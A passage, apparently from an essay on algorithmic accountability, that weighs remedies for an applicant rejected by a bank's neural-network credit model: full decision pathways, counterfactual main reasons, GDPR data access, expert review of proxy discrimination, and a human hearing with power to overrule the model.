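The bank could give her the full decision pathway, with every weight and calculation, but this is the most demanding remedy and the least helpful to her. She would need to understand the pathway to use it, and she doesn't. Even an expert who could follow the calculations might find nothing wrong with them, because the network correctly processed a false record.

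The bank could instead give her the main reasons. It reruns the model and finds that she would have scored 64 without the missed payments, or 61 if she earned €400 more a month. The bank can do this without knowing how the model reached her score. But if it tells her only about the income, she may look for a better-paid job and never discover the error. She also needs to see the data the bank used, which is her right under the GDPR.

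Giving the main reasons for a decision can require more clarity if the applicant asks why the model treats a fact as it does. Suppose the missed payments were hers after all, but the model also marked her down for moving house twice. By rerunning the model, the bank can find out how much the moves lowered her score and whether they lower the scores of other people who move often by as much. But the bank may need an expert who understands part of the pathway to say whether the model penalises moving as a sign of unstable income or uses it with other facts to infer her ethnicity. The applicant needs only the expert's answer and some assurance that it is true.

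Finally, the bank could let her contest the decision before an employee. She might show that the missed payments aren't hers, or explain that she moved to escape a violent partner. The employee then decides the application afresh and gives his own reasons. Neither of them needs to understand the network's decision pathway, but she does need to know the main reasons for the rejection so that she can bring the right evidence. A new decision in her case won't fix the model for other applicants, so the bank still has to investigate any fault she uncovers.

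The hearing is worth having only if the employee has time to examine her evidence and authority to overrule the model. If he runs the application through the network again and reads out the new score, she is no better off than before the hearing.
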